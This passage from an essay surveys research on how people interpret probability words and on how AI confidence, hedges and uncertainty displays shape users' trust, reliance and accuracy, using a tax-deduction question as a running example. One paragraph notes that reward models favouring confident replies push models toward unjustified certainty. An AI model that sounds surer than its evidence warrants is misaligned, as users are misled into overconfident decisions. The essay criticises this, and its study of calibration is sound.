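In British official usage, "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent, but the median reader takes it to mean a higher probability. The participants were mostly native English speakers and unusually well educated, so the general public may disagree more.

The average meaning of "likely" seems to have hardly changed in six decades. The participants' mean was 73 percent, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a 1967 study with a mean of 72 percent. It also cites a 1982 study in which the middle half of the answers ran from 55 to 85 percent.

 

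Suppose an adviser's credence is 60 percent and clients interpret the adviser's words as the quiz participants did. By the earlier formula, the expected Brier penalty would be 0.24 if clients understood the credence as exactly 60 percent. Saying "likely" raises it to about 0.27, because clients on average take the word to mean more than 60 percent and differ among themselves. "Better than even" keeps it below 0.25. Both penalties are much lower than the 0.40 for a plain "yes" that clients take as certain. But "likely" could still mislead a client who should claim the deduction only above 75 percent, since a tenth of participants took the word to mean 85 percent or more.

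Experts interpret probability words differently too, partly because the subject affects what a word means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50 percent or less when it described triggering an avalanche. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The study suggests that some forecasters may regard even a 10 percent chance of an avalanche as high.

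AI models may use yet another scale. *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80 percent when a reader takes it to mean about 65. The underlying research, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), tested models as old as GPT-3.5, so the size of the gap may have changed. Developers can reduce the gap by training a model on a fixed scale. Eikema and colleagues based their scale on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions.

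### What hedges do to trust and accuracy

People respond to how certain an AI sounds. In an experiment with about 208 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI's certainty accounted for 12 percent of the relevant variation in confidence, compared with 3 percent for whether its advice was correct. An overconfident model could therefore make its clients overconfident. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty made no detectable difference to people's confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.

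*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost stopped declining to answer questions once they could ask an AI. This also happened in a version with 310 participants in which every AI answer was wrong.

It is less clear that hedges help people reach the right answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges made users' answers more accurate but made users less confident in the AI's answer and less willing to act on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a comparison in which replies beginning "I'm not sure" reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), confidence scores can bring users' trust into line with the AI's reliability without improving decisions, because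 users can't tell which of several equally confident answers are wrong.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a hedge's value. Suppose a reader has to answer yes or no and knows only that an adviser said "yes, 60 percent". The reader's best answer is "yes", as it would be after a plain "yes", so even a perfect hedge can't improve accuracy. Hedges help people who have other evidence, can look for more, or can decide how much to risk. An experiment that let participants bet different amounts on each answer would be a better test of advice.

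### The preference for decisive answers

Developers may worry that users will dislike a model that hedges. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the objection that users prefer decisive answers, and that constant hedging creates friction and can look like incompetence. Professionals face the same problem. Wood LLP notes that clients may prefer a one-sided opinion to a "wishy-washy" one.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) provides some evidence for this preference, suggesting that users may favor an answer over a refusal even when the answer is less reliable. In an exploratory analysis, users who thought the AI was more confident also tended to be more satisfied. This is only a correlation, and it concerns satisfaction rather than judgements of competence. The evidence against refusals also doesn't apply in the same way to hedged answers, which still give the user something to act on.

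By contrast, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than overconfident or underconfident wording. People may therefore prefer answers that are no vaguer than necessary. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The same rule would suit an AI, which can recommend an action firmly and still state its doubt.

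If users do prefer unjustified certainty, developers have reason to be careful with user ratings, because a model trained on them would learn to sound sure. Reward models that score confident replies higher already encourage this.

### Attaching doubt to one claim

Yona and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that a hedge need not cover the whole answer. A model could flag a single date or line of code as uncertain and state the rest plainly. This seems sensible, since a reader would know what to check, but the researchers don't test it.

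In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw doubtful words highlighted in red. Everyone could search the web and follow links before answering.

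Highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also made them less likely to check the facts elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues say this may be because the questions were so hard.

These results suggest that more precise hedges don't necessarily make people more careful. Readers may have assumed the unhighlighted text was safe to trust, although the experiment doesn't establish why agreement rose. It also wasn't a fair test of a well-placed hedge. The highlighting was based on token probabilities, which can be low because several synonyms would fit, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty scores. A sentence such as "I'm unsure of this date" might work better than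 highlighting many words in red.

### Numbers, words and what would change the answer

Numbers are the clearest way to state a credence, because they avoid the disagreement over what "likely" means, but tax lawyers resist using them. Rothman says numbers suggest more precision than legal judgement allows, and that probability means little when nobody can repeat the case many times. The second objection is weaker for an AI, because it answers enough questions for a developer to check its calibration, at least where the outcomes are known.

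Rounding deals with much of the first objection. More than half the percentages in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in five, so "about 60 percent" is as precise as most people's estimates. Rounding would also hide many of the small differences between a model's replies. Words are still useful for making an answer easy to read, as long as the number comes with them.

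To help a client reduce their doubt, an adviser has to say what would change the answer. Stating the doubt as a number or a word isn't enough. ODNI asks analysts to identify developments that would alter their judgements, and a doctor's list of diagnoses leads naturally to the next test. A client can often check the fact that a credence of 60 percent depends on, even though they can't check the credence itself. The nearest thing to this in the experiments is the diagram of argument steps, which discouraged checking. An adviser should therefore probably name one specific thing to check instead of showing the whole argument.

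For the tax question, the adviser could say, "You can probably deduct it, with about a 60 percent chance of success. The weak point is proving that you use the room only for work, so a dated record of its use would strengthen your claim."
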